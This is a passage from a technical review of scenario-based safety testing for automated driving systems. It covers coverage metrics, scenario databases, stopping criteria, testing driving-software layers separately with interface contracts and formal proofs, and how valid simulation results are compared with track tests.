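The researchers then checked whether the simplified version led to the same verdict. Recall is the share of failures in the original events that also occur in the simplified ones. Precision is the share of failures in the simplified events that also occur in the originals. Suppose 100 original events end in failure, and the simplified versions fail in 60 of those and in 20 others. Recall is then 60% and precision 75%. The F1 score combines the two:

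F1 = 2 × recall × precision / (recall + precision) = 0.67

The regulation's description of a braking car ahead did badly in most comparisons, mainly because the simplified events missed failures that occurred in the original events. For cut-ins, adding the other car's acceleration improved the F1 score. Treating the lane change as instantaneous usually lowered the score considerably, because the simulated driver had less time to react and failed in events that were harmless in reality. Descriptions with four or five parameters calculated from the recorded movements generally did best for cut-ins.

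The best choice of parameters also depended on the driver model and on whether failure was defined as a collision or only a dangerously short time to collision. A manufacturer therefore cannot simply adopt a description that worked for another system. De Gelder and Op den Camp recommend that the regulation require a justification for the chosen parameters, which it currently does not.

Adding parameters makes the number of tests a problem again. Five values of acceleration would turn the 120,000 cut-ins into 600,000. The minimum number of tests for pairs and triples would not change, but the tester would also need enough traffic data to estimate how often each acceleration occurs together with the other values.

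### Realistic values for the regulation's scenarios

Regulation No. 157 leaves most parameter values open, so a tester needs another source for them. An earlier project published 15 executable scenarios based on the regulation, each with only one set of values. Tenbrock, König and colleagues (2021), in *The ConScenD Dataset*, considered one set too few because drivers cut in and brake in many different ways.

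They therefore extracted concrete scenarios from highD, which contains about 110,000 vehicles and 44,500 kilometres of driving. At that time the regulation limited automated lane keeping to 60 km/h, so they kept only events in which the following vehicle was travelling at 70 km/h or less. For braking, they also required a deceleration above 2 m/s². This left 136 cut-ins and 38 braking events. Scenarios in which vehicles swerve within their lanes bring the data set to more than 340 scenarios.

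The recordings supplied realistic variety, including eight cut-ins that began less than 5 metres ahead, but not the extremes. After filtering, the hardest braking was 3.3 m/s², while the regulation requires a test with at least 6 m/s². The filter had removed harder braking that occurred at higher speeds. A manufacturer that tested only the remaining values would miss the emergency braking that the regulation requires.

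The sideways position of the car cutting in also differed between the simulations and the recordings, by 0.4 metres on average, and the simulated lane changes tended to be a little gentler. These differences could matter for a rule that depends on when a tyre is 0.3 metres past a lane marking.

### Complete coverage of what?

Whether a manufacturer's tests achieve 100% coverage depends on what it counts. *Use of scenarios to demonstrate the safety of automated road transport systems* (DGITM, 2023), a guidance document from the French transport ministry, quotes UN guidelines that describe coverage as "considered cases out of total cases". The number of possible scenarios is practically infinite, so somebody has to define a finite list before calculating a percentage.

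| Coverage of | Complete when | What the tests may still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Every requirement has a test | Other ways of violating the same requirement |
| The ODD | Every listed condition occurs in enough scenarios | Conditions nobody listed, and combinations of conditions |
| Recorded data | Every moment of the recordings belongs to a scenario | Events that did not happen during the recordings |
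| Parameter combinations | Every combination of t chosen values occurs | Values between the steps, and parameters left out |

De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, show how two of these measures can diverge. They divided highD into ten categories of scenario, such as cut-ins and overtaking, and labelled the scenarios with 18 tags, such as "truck" or "changing lane left". Their measure for the ODD counts how many scenarios in each category have each tag, up to a target n:

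coverage = sum of min(n, number of scenarios) / (n × number of tags × number of categories)

With a target of ten, coverage was 100%, because each of the 180 combinations of tag and category occurred at least ten times. With a target of 100, coverage was lower. For instance, a vehicle changed lane to the right in only 12 of the scenarios in which the ADS vehicle changed lane in front of another, so that combination reached 12% of the target.

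Although ODD coverage was complete with a target of ten, only about 75% of the recorded time fell into any of the ten categories. During the rest, no vehicle near the ADS vehicle did anything the categories described. Adding the category "no leading vehicle" would have raised this figure to 100%. The researchers point out that a category as general as "driving on a motorway" would also raise it to 100% without describing anything useful.

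The 18 tags covered only the types, positions and movements of vehicles, so an assessor could not conclude from the 100% that the data included rain, darkness or roadworks. A manufacturer can make such omissions less likely by deriving its tags from a standard list of ODD conditions, but the ADS may also meet conditions outside the ODD that its designers chose. De Gelder and colleagues regard the match between the ODD and the conditions the ADS actually meets as a separate research question.

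Covering every item on the list does not guarantee complete data either. A database may contain hundreds of cut-ins in rain but lack the path of a motorcycle that the cameras failed to detect, so the simulation would omit the most dangerous vehicle.

### Shared scenario databases

A single manufacturer's recordings contain few rare events, so several projects are trying to make scenarios available to everyone. SUNRISE, an EU-funded project that supported both of de Gelder's studies, works on a common safety assessment framework that connects existing scenario databases. SYNERGIES, another European project, is developing a shared collection of real and synthetic scenarios. The projects aim to let manufacturers and assessors find scenarios for a given ODD without each recording the same roads.

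The French guidance describes building such a library from system design, risk analyses, accidents, recorded driving and expert opinion, then adding new scenarios from vehicles in service. One operator's accident could then become a test for all the other operators. However, if every contributor records motorways in good weather, even many more scenarios will add little about icy country roads.

DGITM recommends choosing parameter values at random as far as possible, so that developers can't tune their systems to known tests, but acknowledges that this takes more work. O'Malley proposes two sets of tests: one that is the same for all vehicles with the same ODD, so that they can be compared, and one that is partly random.

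Sharing also requires a common format, and even that may not be enough. Tenbrock and colleagues wrote their scenarios in OpenSCENARIO, a standard format, but had to prepare separate files for two simulators because one counted relative lanes in the opposite direction from the other and did not support the same curved lane change. Two test houses could therefore run what they believe is the same cut-in and get different results for reasons unrelated to the ADS.

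### When testing may stop

Full coverage does not show how often the ADS will fail, though it is a convenient point to stop testing. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, argue that the decision to stop should depend on the remaining risk and how much of it the assessor accepts.

They measure this risk as the probability of failure in a scenario chosen at random from those the ADS will meet. If pᵢ is the share of logical scenario i on the road and θᵢ the probability of failure in it, the total is

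θ = p₁θ₁ + p₂θ₂ + … + pₙθₙ

For an imaginary ADS that meets only three kinds of scenario, the calculation might look like this:

| Scenario | Share on the road | Probability of failure | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following another vehicle | 90% | 1 in a million | 0.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Cut-in | 9.9% | 1 in 100,000 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Obstacle in the lane | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |

The total is 2.9 × 10⁻⁶, or one failure in about 350,000 scenarios. If the accepted limit is one in a million, the manufacturer has to improve the ADS, even though its tests may cover every scenario on the list. In practice, the manufacturer would know only upper limits for the three probabilities, so more tests could also lower the estimate. Obstacle scenarios are 900 times rarer than following scenarios but contribute about as much risk.

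The number of faults found is also a poor guide to when to stop testing. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation. A team could fix hundreds of these faults and hardly improve safety, while still missing a single common fault.

Nor does scenario-based testing always find the important faults faster than random driving. Suppose a single fault causes a failure in one of every 10,000 scenarios on the road, and all these failures occur within one of ten logical scenarios. A tester can run 1,000 tests, either chosen at random as they occur in traffic or divided equally among the ten. Within each logical scenario, the concrete scenarios have their normal frequencies. Applying the paper's model to this example gives the following chances of finding the fault:

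| Share of traffic in the affected logical scenario | 1,000 random tests | 100 tests of each logical scenario |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 50% | 10% | 2% |

Dividing the tests equally among scenarios works well when the fault is in a rare scenario, which random tests would seldom reach, but if the fault is in a common one, the tester runs 900 of the 1,000 tests on other scenarios. Since nobody knows in advance where the faults are, a mix of equally divided and random tests is easier to defend than either alone.

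Testing may also have to stop because something is wrong. O'Malley lists five reasons to stop. One is that the vehicle has reached the required scores. The other four are an unexplained difference between simulation and a physical test, a safety-critical event on the track, a safety-critical event that the vehicle causes on a public road, and road conditions that the description of the ODD cannot represent. After a safety-critical event on the track, the developer has to change the hardware or software and restart the process from the beginning.

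Even a justified decision to stop testing applies only to the traffic assumed in the calculation. If the imaginary ADS moves to a city where obstacles make up 1% of scenarios instead of 0.1%, its probability of failure roughly quadruples, even with the same software.

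## Testing the parts of the driving system separately

Many parameters affect only one part of an ADS. Low sun, for example, can blind a camera but does not affect the brakes. A tester who always runs the whole ADS has to combine positions of the sun with conditions that matter only to the brakes. Testing the camera software and the brakes separately avoids these combinations.

### A criterion for each layer

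In *Functional decomposition*, Amersbach and Winner (2019) develop an approach they first proposed in 2017. They split the driving function into six layers, following a model of the human driving task, and test each layer at its interfaces with the others. Each test needs its own pass criterion, which the regulations do not supply. Regulation No. 157, for example, specifies which collisions the vehicle must avoid, but not how early its software must detect the other car.

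Engineers can derive the missing criteria with a fault-tree analysis, which starts from a failure of the whole vehicle and works back to its possible causes. Amersbach and Winner use the example of a physically avoidable collision with an obstacle. The vehicle may collide because it detects the obstacle too late, misclassifies it, predicts its movement wrongly, plans a poor manoeuvre or executes a good one badly. Any one of these failures could cause the collision, so every layer has to meet its criterion.

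To put figures on the example, suppose the vehicle travels at 90 km/h and a broken-down car comes into view 100 metres ahead. Braking to a stop at 6 m/s² takes 52 metres. The vehicle covers the other 48 metres in 1.9 seconds, which the engineer can divide among the layers:

| Layer | Task | Criterion in this example |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Information access | Get a view of the car | Clear view from 100 metres |
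| 1. Detection | Register an object | Within 0.6 s |
| 2. Classification | Identify it as a car | Within a further 0.3 s |
| 3. Prediction | Estimate how it will move | Within a further 0.2 s |
| 4. Planning | Choose to brake at 6 m/s² | Within a further 0.4 s |
| 5. Execution | Reach that braking | Within a further 0.4 s |

If every layer meets its criterion, the vehicle stops just short of the car. Testers can check detection by replaying recorded sensor data, without a moving vehicle. They can test planning by giving the software a list of objects, without simulating camera images.

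The collision determines the total of 1.9 seconds, but the engineer chooses how to divide it. Faster brakes would leave more time for detection, so another manufacturer could set different criteria for the same collision, just as it could divide an accepted rate of harm differently among the functions of its ADS.

Perception tests also need a rule for which objects matter. *Conservative Estimation of Perception Relevance of Dynamic Objects for Safe Trajectories* (2023) notes that requirements on a vehicle's behaviour generally do not apply directly to its perception, and counts an object as relevant if the vehicle has to act because of it. The broken-down car is relevant, while a car behind the barrier on the opposite carriageway usually is not. A test that counted every missed object equally could fail a safe system, or pass one that detects hundreds of irrelevant cars but misses the one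 in its path.

How much inaccuracy is tolerable depends on the layers that follow. A 2024 thesis from TU Dortmund, *Between environmental perception and decision-making*, therefore derives requirements for perception by simulating perception together with a given decision-making module. If the manufacturer replaces that module with one that brakes later, the old perception requirements may be too lenient.

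### The estimate of 2019

Amersbach and Winner estimated the saving for a system that drives on German motorways and may ask a person to take over. They used nine logical scenarios. Eight came from the German research project PEGASUS: free driving, following, changing lane, a cut-in, a cut-out, a cut-through, passing an obstacle and approaching the end of a traffic jam. The ninth represents a Tesla crash in Switzerland in May 2016.

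The parameters and step sizes were assumed because there were no empirical data for them. Testing every combination would have taken about 10³¹ tests. The level of t-wise coverage an ADS needs was also assumed, with results calculated for a best case of 3-wise and a worst case of 10-wise coverage.

The study considers three effects of testing layers separately:

| Effect | Where it shrinks the test suite | Where it enlarges it |
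|---|---|---|
| Each layer depends on fewer parameters | By about half at high coverage | At low coverage |
| A simpler layer needs lower coverage | By a factor of about ten if t falls by one | No such case |
| Similar scenarios share their perception tests | By more than half at low coverage | At 9-wise coverage and above |

The lower coverage is based on the idea that failures in a simple layer depend on fewer conditions than failures in the whole ADS. Scenarios such as a cut-in and a lane change can share perception tests because the sun can be in the same positions in both. However, the shared scenario has to include every parameter that affects perception in any of the original scenarios, and at high coverage these extra parameters add more tests than sharing saves.

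Together, the effects gave these results:

| Coverage | Tests of the whole system | Layer tests | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-wise | 6.8 million | 50,000 | About 130-fold |
| 10-wise | 6.7 × 10¹⁴ | 3.1 × 10¹³ | About 20-fold |

A simulator that takes ten seconds per test could run the 50,000 layer tests in six days. The larger suite would take almost a thousand years even at a thousand tests per second, so decomposition alone would not make that suite feasible.

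Most of the saving probably depends on the assumption that layers need less coverage. At 10-wise coverage, having fewer parameters per layer only halved the test suite, and sharing perception tests enlarged it, so these two changes leave a factor of about ten unexplained. Amersbach and Winner acknowledge that they lacked the failure data to check the assumption.

They expected other parameters and step sizes to change the totals but not the comparison between the two methods. Amersbach's dissertation, *Functional Decomposition Approach* (2020), gives a more cautious estimate. It puts the saving at up to two orders of magnitude, depending strongly on the required coverage and the step sizes. Amersbach leaves both for further research, so the 2019 figures remain an early estimate. Later studies have mostly examined how to specify and combine the layers, which affects whether the saving is real.

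### Splitting the cut-in

The six-parameter cut-in from the previous section has 120,000 combinations. Suppose perception depended only on the parameters with 20, 10 and 5 values, and planning only on those with 10, 4 and 3. Testing every combination within each layer would then take

20 × 10 × 5 + 10 × 4 × 3 = 1,000 + 120 = 1,120

tests, less than a hundredth of the original number. The same split shows why decomposition can increase the number of tests at low coverage. Covering every pair of values takes at least 200 tests of the whole ADS, but 200 for perception and another 40 for planning.

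Some of the actual parameters affect both planning and perception. Planning depends on the vehicle's own speed, the gap, the closing speed and the sideways speed, which have 10,000 combinations. Perception depends on the gap, the sideways speed, the weather and the type of vehicle, which have 600. The total is 10,600, about an eleventh of the original. But planning also depends on the weather, because the vehicle must brake earlier on a wet road. Including weather in the planning tests raises the total to 40,600, about a third of the original.

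Someone has to decide which parameters affect which layer, and wrongly excluding a parameter removes tests that were needed. For example, the difference between a hedge and a wall can affect the planner, even though the vehicle cannot drive through either. A pedestrian may step through a gap in a hedge, and a planner that allows for this will behave differently beside a hedge than beside a wall.

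UNICARagil, a German research project that built modular driverless prototypes, simulated driving in circles of different sizes to test the software that keeps the vehicle on its planned path. The team chose circles because experts expected high sideways acceleration to challenge the software. The largest deviations occurred at the entrance to the circle, where the vehicle's rate of turning changed abruptly. A test plan that varied only the sideways acceleration could have missed this change in turning rate, which was the more important parameter.

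### When every layer passes and the vehicle fails

Even when the parameters are divided correctly, layers that pass separately can still make a vehicle that fails. In the earlier cut-in at 90 and 54 km/h, the gap at lane intrusion is 13 metres. If the brakes respond at once, braking uses 8.3 metres, which leaves 4.7 metres, or 0.47 seconds, for perception and planning together.

Suppose each normally takes 0.15 seconds, but perception takes 0.30 seconds in rain and planning takes 0.30 seconds in dense traffic:

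| Perception | Planning | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 s | 0.15 s | Gap shrinks to 1.7 m |
| 0.30 s | 0.15 s | Gap shrinks to 0.2 m |
| 0.15 s | 0.30 s | Gap shrinks to 0.2 m |
| 0.30 s | 0.30 s | Contact at 14 km/h |

Testers will accept 0.30 seconds whether they examine perception with normal planning or planning with normal perception. Only a test that combines rain and dense traffic reveals the collision, and separating the layers removed that combination.

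The engineer can prevent this by limiting each layer to 0.23 seconds. Both slow layers then fail their tests, but a perception layer that always takes 0.30 seconds also fails, even if the planner never takes more than 0.15 and the vehicle would be safe. Criteria strict enough to work in every combination can therefore reject acceptable designs.

Other failures arise even when every module meets its specification. In UNICARagil, the planning software took the vehicle's position from a camera-based source, while the control software used satellite navigation and motion sensors. The two positions could differ, which would have increased the control error, and the design lacked a function to correct the offset. The project also found that modules defined the vehicle's heading angle differently.

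Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *MoDitector*, measured how errors in one module relate to failures of the whole system. They used Pylot, an open driving system with separate modules, in the CARLA simulator. From runs that had ended without a failure they picked 100, and then disturbed the output of one module at a time. The table gives the share of runs that failed:

| Disturbed output, with the three limits on the error | Small error | Medium error | Large error |
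|---|---|---|---|
| Detected objects (10%, 20%, 50%) | 3% | 6% | 19% |
| Predicted paths (0.1, 0.5, 1 m) | 1% | 17% | 45% |
| Planned path (0.1, 0.2, 0.5 m) | 3% | 15% | 31% |

Most small and medium errors were harmless, so a layer test that rejected all of them would be needlessly strict. Wang and colleagues also ran two existing programs that search for collisions. One found 98 collisions and the other found 265. The researchers could not attribute 47 of the 98 and 190 of the 265 to a single module, typically because several modules had made errors.

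This suggests that combinations matter, but it does not show that a vehicle can crash when all its layers pass their tests. Wang and colleagues counted an error only if it exceeded a tolerance, so some of those modules might also have failed a layer test. They judged the planner by whether its path avoided the objects that perception had reported, not the real ones, so if perception missed a car and the planner steered into it, only perception would be at fault.

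An error can also cause others downstream. *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation* (2026) gives the example of a noisy camera image that leads to a detection error a moment later. According to the paper, neither error necessarily causes a crash by itself, but a reliability model that ignores the connection between them may underestimate the risk to the whole system.

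Combined failures may still be rare. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) modelled vehicles whose perception and decision-making could each fail. Perception and decision-making both failed in the same hazardous situation much less often than decision-making failed after a correct detection. The researchers note that this result depends on the parameters they chose.

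How often failures coincide depends on whether they have a common cause. If slow perception and slow planning each occur in 1% of cut-ins and are independent, they coincide in one cut-in in 10,000. If heavy rain causes both, they may coincide in one in 100. In *Ansätze für eine modulare Absicherung hochautomatisierter Fahrzeuge*, a German dissertation on approving vehicle modules separately, Klamann (2024) points out that ISO 21448 lets manufacturers divide functions to reduce statistical testing only if the modules are sufficiently independent. The standard does not explain how to achieve or demonstrate this independence.

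### Assumptions and guarantees at the interfaces

One way to control these dependencies is to write a contract for each interface, listing what a module may assume about its inputs and must guarantee about its outputs. For the cut-in, the contract might state that perception must report the other car's position to within 0.5 metres, no later than 0.23 seconds after lane intrusion, provided the rain stays below a stated intensity. Planning may assume it receives such a report, and would have to issue a braking command within a further 0.23 seconds.

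Testers can then test the planner without the real perception software by giving it positions with every error and delay that the contract permits. Accurate, on-time positions alone would not be enough, because the real perception software's errors and delays may be as large as the contract allows.

Contracts of this kind came up in aviation long before automated cars. Klamann describes a proposal by Rushby and Miner for certifying aircraft software in modules. They concluded that the modules must not be tightly coupled or depend on each other in complex ways, but did not explain how to achieve this.

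An ordinary interface description covers the format and meaning of the data. In 2023 Klamann and Winner added what influences the data and how the data affects other modules and the vehicle. For a planned path, the format might be a list of positions and times, and the meaning would include which point on the vehicle each position refers to. Spray from a lorry, for example, can influence the path because it shortens the sensors' view and may make the planner change the path abruptly. A tester who knows this can test the control software with abrupt changes instead of discovering them after integration.

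Experts may still overlook an influence. *Towards a Data-Based Interface Definition to Support a Modular Safety Approval* (2024) argues that it is hard to show that methods based on expert knowledge are complete, and proposes using data to define the interfaces as well. The paper applies this method to a modular vehicle in simulation, with a reduced ODD, so the method has not yet been tested in dense city traffic.

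Some assumptions can be monitored while the vehicle drives. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (Schubert, Loba and colleagues, 2026) discusses a vehicle approaching a pedestrian crossing. The vehicle cannot directly measure its probability of missing a pedestrian, because a missed pedestrian never appears in its data. Engineers can instead use indirect signs, such as disagreement between several neural networks, or the weather and time of day. The interface has to define what each value means and when it must arrive. If the signs suggest that perception may no longer meet a guarantee, the vehicle can slow down before relying on that guarantee.

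Circular dependencies between contracts make them harder to check. For example, planning may choose a speed that is safe for the detection distance perception guarantees, while perception guarantees that distance only below a certain speed. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) predicts that current methods of modular assurance will reach their limits with circular reasoning.

### Proving that the breakdown is correct

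A set of contracts is useful only if meeting all of them ensures that the vehicle meets the original requirement. Krook, Selvaraj and colleagues (2022), in *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases*, propose a mathematical proof of this step, checked by computer. Their example starts from the requirement that the vehicle must not hit pedestrians. They divide the ADS into sensing, planning and execution, and state conditions for these and for the ODD:

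| Part | Condition |
|---|---|
| ODD | The vehicle does not reverse, and pedestrians cross no faster than a stated limit |
| Sensing | A pedestrian within range is at most a distance ε closer than reported, and one who is ahead never appears to be behind |
| Planning | If the situation is not safe, request the hardest braking |
| Execution | Braking falls short of the request by at most δ |

"Safe" means, for instance, that the vehicle can still stop if the pedestrian steps into the road. The proof has to cover every movement and timing that the conditions allow. In the cut-in example, an attempt to prove that 0.30 seconds for each layer is enough would fail because the conditions allow both delays at once, so finding the problem would not depend on a test happening to combine them.

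Real components sometimes violate their conditions, so Krook and colleagues also assign probabilities. If a pedestrian enters the vehicle's path once in 1,000 hours, and the accepted rate of impacts below 10 km/h is one in 100,000 hours, at most one encounter in 100 may end in such an impact. The engineer can divide this probability of 0.01 among the components, for instance 0.006 for sensing, 0.003 for planning and 0.001 for execution.

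The chance that at least one component violates its condition can never exceed the sum of the individual probabilities, even if the failures are not independent, for example because heavy rain affects all three components. This calculation does not include the ODD condition, which Krook and colleagues assume without evidence. The proof therefore does not cover a pedestrian who runs faster than the limit.

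The proof also makes some tests easier. Testers can check most of the sensing condition on recorded data and much of the planning condition with prepared inputs. Execution still needs tests in which the vehicle responds to its own braking, but these do not depend on the other components. By the rule of thumb for failure-free runs, testers need about 500 representative encounters without a violation to show that sensing violates its condition in fewer than 0.6% of encounters. The accepted rate of impacts at 30 to 40 km/h is a thousand times lower, so showing that the vehicle meets it in a similar way would take about 500,000 encounters.

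*Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) makes the related statistical argument that, if conditions on the components are sufficient for the vehicle's safety, testers need less data to demonstrate those conditions than to road-test the whole vehicle. Its worked example is deliberately simple. Krook and colleagues also use simple models, and they assume that a proof exists rather than presenting one. They call for case studies of complex systems, which would show whether engineers can write conditions that are both provable and achievable.

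### Approving a module after a change

Contracts could save the most work after an update. If a manufacturer changes only the perception software and the new version still meets its contract, the manufacturer might not need to test planning and braking again. Klamann investigates whether approving the modules could entirely replace testing the whole vehicle. Manufacturers could then reuse approved modules in other vehicles, and suppliers could take over part of the responsibility for safety.

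Testers can evaluate an updated perception module without new drives. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) describes an industry white paper that recommends storing raw sensor data and reprocessing it with each new version of the module. The recordings must cover the ODD sufficiently, and testers need accurate reference data to compare the results with.

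An update can make the vehicle less safe even if it meets its contract. Suppose the old software always reported cars 0.3 metres too close, and the new version reports them 0.4 metres too far away. Both errors are within the tolerance of 0.5 metres, but the vehicle now brakes as if it had 0.7 metres more room than before. In the cut-in with 0.2 metres to spare, that could cause a collision. The planner's old approval remains valid only if its tests covered the whole tolerance, not just the old software's errors. Klamann notes that machine learning makes it particularly difficult to decide which details an interface description must include, because learned software can react to slight changes in its input.

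UNICARagil was designed to be modular, but Klamann found that its modules were not fully separate. The function that brings the vehicle to a safe stop used several software services, and different services shared a computer. If an updated service needs more computing time, an unchanged service on the same computer may respond late.

Tests after integration also revealed faults that the module tests had missed. Klamann linked each fault to at least one item in the extended interface description that could have helped avoid or reveal it. This is encouraging, but the relevant item is easier to find once the fault is known. The example description covers the planned path, and Klamann expects perception interfaces to be harder because more factors influence them.

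Manufacturers therefore still need some tests of the complete vehicle. ISO 26262 requires the final safety validation at that level, and Regulation No. 157 prescribes track tests of the vehicle. Krook and colleagues expect a breakdown into components to reduce the number of these tests but not eliminate them.

The remaining tests can concentrate on what layer tests leave out, such as slow perception together with slow planning, or heavy use of a shared computer. The method of Wang and colleagues can help choose these tests, because it searches for collisions in which only one selected module makes an error. Across four modules, it found 217 such collisions on average, compared with 79 for the best existing method. Testers should also include randomly chosen scenarios in which the layer tests predict a pass, because one collision that the vehicle should have avoided would disprove the prediction.

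### Driving systems without layers

An end-to-end driving system may have no layers to test, because a single neural network can do the whole task without producing an intermediate list of detected objects. A criterion such as "detect the car within 0.6 seconds" then cannot be applied. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026) points out that ISO 26262 assigns safety requirements to components whose possible failures engineers can list, and that the standard needs adapting for machine learning.

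Such a system avoids some of the faults found in UNICARagil because it has no internal interface at which two teams could define an angle differently. But testers can observe only its inputs and outputs, so they have to test the ADS as a whole, which brings the cut-in back to 120,000 combinations.

Developers can keep part of the layered structure by training several modules together and making their intermediate results readable. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* discusses such designs. However, the planner may not use a readable list of objects, or may also respond to other signals from the network. Testers could check this by removing a pedestrian from the list and seeing whether the vehicle still brakes. If it does, the planner has another source of information, and testing the list alone does not cover everything that determines the planner's behaviour.

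Another option is to add a separate safety mechanism. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes designs in which the network proposes a manoeuvre and other software monitors or restricts it. Testers can derive a criterion for that software, such as braking whenever the distance to an obstacle becomes too short. But the software must also detect the obstacle, and if it relies on the same camera as the network, both may miss the same pedestrian.

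Researchers have also begun to apply formal proofs to the networks themselves. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* describes this work as much less developed than benchmark testing. *Testing Between the Test Cases* verifies a network's steering in poor visibility, using a simulator, two roads and a single camera. The network had learned only to steer, so the results do not cover braking for a pedestrian.

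## When a test result is credible evidence

A test result, whether from a single layer or the whole vehicle, can be credible evidence for some claims and not others. It must measure what the claim is about and be valid for the conditions the claim covers. Another tester must be able to repeat the test with a similar outcome, and an assessor must be able to check how the manufacturer obtained the result.

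Suppose a tester hides a dummy in pale clothing behind a parked van on a dry track at noon, and moves it out when the ADS vehicle is 25 metres away and travelling at 40 km/h. The vehicle stops within 16 metres in all 20 runs. An independent instrument records its speed and position, and the report gives the software version. These runs are sound evidence that the vehicle stops in time on a dry road when a clearly visible pedestrian appears 25 metres ahead. Even 2,000 more runs at noon would not provide evidence that it recognises people in dark clothing at dusk.

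### Choosing between simulation, track and road

An engineer can choose between simulation, track and road for a test requirement by asking what each would distort. For the duty to stop for pedestrians at dusk, for example, a simulator can show how late the vehicle can detect a pedestrian and still stop. The simulator doesn't need a realistic picture of dusk, because the tester sets the moment of detection. Measuring how far away the camera recognises a person in dark clothing requires real light, fabric and optics, so this test belongs on a track. The manufacturer can learn how often people cross unlit roads in the ODD only from real traffic.

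A physical test can distort the result too. A track with more grip than the roads in the ODD makes the brakes look better than they are, so the EU rules require the test site to match the ODD in characteristics such as friction. The EU's tests of compliance with traffic rules take place on public roads, and only where testers can run them safely.

Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *Methodology for Test Case Allocation based on a Formalized ODD*, propose using software to match test cases to test environments. They describe both with the same template, which has about 300 ODD parameters, including the type of site and the position of the sun. The entries for a test case are the conditions it needs, and those for a simulator or track are the conditions it can provide.

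These parameters do not show how realistic an environment is or whether it protects people, so the template has four more attributes, each rated from 1 (low) to 3 (high). The table gives the typical ratings. In a hardware-in-the-loop test, a real component such as a control unit works with simulated inputs or surroundings.

| Attribute | Simulation | Hardware-in-the-loop | Proving ground |
|---|---|---|---|
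| Protects people from dangerous tests | High | High | Low |
| Can handle complex tests | High for the simulator in the case study | Medium | Limited by practical difficulties |
| Reproduces surroundings and road users accurately | Usually lower | Usually low | High |
| Uses a system close to the production version | Usually lower | High | High |

The software accepts a test environment only if it meets every requirement in the test case. Skoglund and colleagues deliberately left cost and scheduling out of this comparison, so a simulator gains no advantage from being cheaper. An assessor can run the same comparison afterwards to check whether the manufacturer chose suitable environments.

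### The reversing truck

The case study is a function that reverses a semitrailer truck up to a dock at a logistics site. A fixed camera at the site monitors the area behind the truck for people and objects. The function works only in daytime. Because the camera cannot turn away from the sun, low sun from one direction causes glare that may hide a person.

The researchers considered CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and a hardware-in-the-loop rig with a scale-model truck. CARLA can put the sun anywhere in the sky, so it meets the ODD entries. But the researchers judged that it cannot reproduce the glare reliably. They lowered its rating for the realism of the tested system from 2 to 1 when the sun is within 10 degrees of a compass bearing of 126 degrees and no more than 10 degrees above the horizon. For the glare test, the software rejected CARLA and accepted the rig.

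The comparison is only as reliable as the ratings, which people assign. Skoglund and colleagues support the glare rule with one image from each environment, with the sun at 6 degrees in the simulator and 9 degrees on the rig, rather than figures on how often the software detected a person. The rule also changes the simulator's rating abruptly, from unreliable with the sun at 10 degrees to adequate at 11 degrees, although real glare fades gradually. The researchers recommend repeating tests close to such limits in a more reliable environment.

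They also acknowledge a problem with numerical ranges. The software accepts a test environment if the value the test requires is no higher than the maximum the environment can provide, so a climate chamber that reaches 40 °C would count as suitable for a test at −20 °C. The method is a proof of concept, and its four ratings are provisional. Its main contribution is that engineers must write down their reason for using a simulator, so that an assessor can dispute it.

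### What a manufacturer has to show about a simulation

A manufacturer that uses simulation for EU approval must demonstrate the tool's scope, its validity for the given scenario, and how well its results agree with physical tests. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*, the European Commission's guidance (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, 2025), calls it crucial that the authority approve the simulation methods before the manufacturer uses them in the approval procedure. The authority may also check the methods with its own physical tests.

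The scope defines which claims the simulation may support. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars, accepts simulation as an input to its ratings. Its *Safe Driving Crash Avoidance Virtual Testing* (2025) defines "perfect perception" as a setting in which every object is certain to exist and appears as soon as the real sensors would have classified it under ideal conditions. A simulation with that setting can show whether a car brakes in time for a cyclist it has detected, but not whether it would detect a cyclist in rain. The protocol also has a qualification stage for the simulation model, with its own scenarios and acceptance criteria.

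Known limits are conditions that fall within the scope but where the simulator is unreliable, such as the glare in the truck example. A manufacturer that documents a limit should also say which physical test covers that condition.

Agreement with physical tests needs a stated measure, and the choice of measure matters. Suppose a manufacturer stages five cut-ins on a track, repeats them in the simulator and records the smallest gap between the vehicles:

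| Cut-in | Gap on the track (m) | Gap in the simulator (m) | Error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 0.6 |

The two sets of gaps rise and fall together almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.998, but correlation does not measure whether the gaps are the same size. The simulator overstates every gap, by 0.4 metres on average, so a simulated gap of 0.3 metres could be a collision on the road.

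The manufacturer could subtract a safety margin from every simulated gap. The largest error so far, 0.6 metres, would be a poor choice of margin because, if the next cut-in is comparable to these five, there is a one-in-six chance that its error will be larger. A useful statement of agreement therefore includes the average error, the largest error the manufacturer will tolerate, and the number and range of the comparisons. The range matters because five cut-ins on a dry track give no information about the errors on a wet one.

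### The gap between simulation and reality

Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, reviewed 235 studies that measure this gap or try to reduce it. They distinguish two ways the gap can mislead testers. A simulator that is more benign than reality hides real failures, which creates false confidence. A simulator can also produce failures that wouldn't occur in reality, and these false alarms lead engineers to spend time on defects the vehicle doesn't have.

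For approval, false confidence is the more dangerous error, and a single figure for agreement can conceal it. Suppose a manufacturer runs 100 scenarios both in the simulator and on a track:

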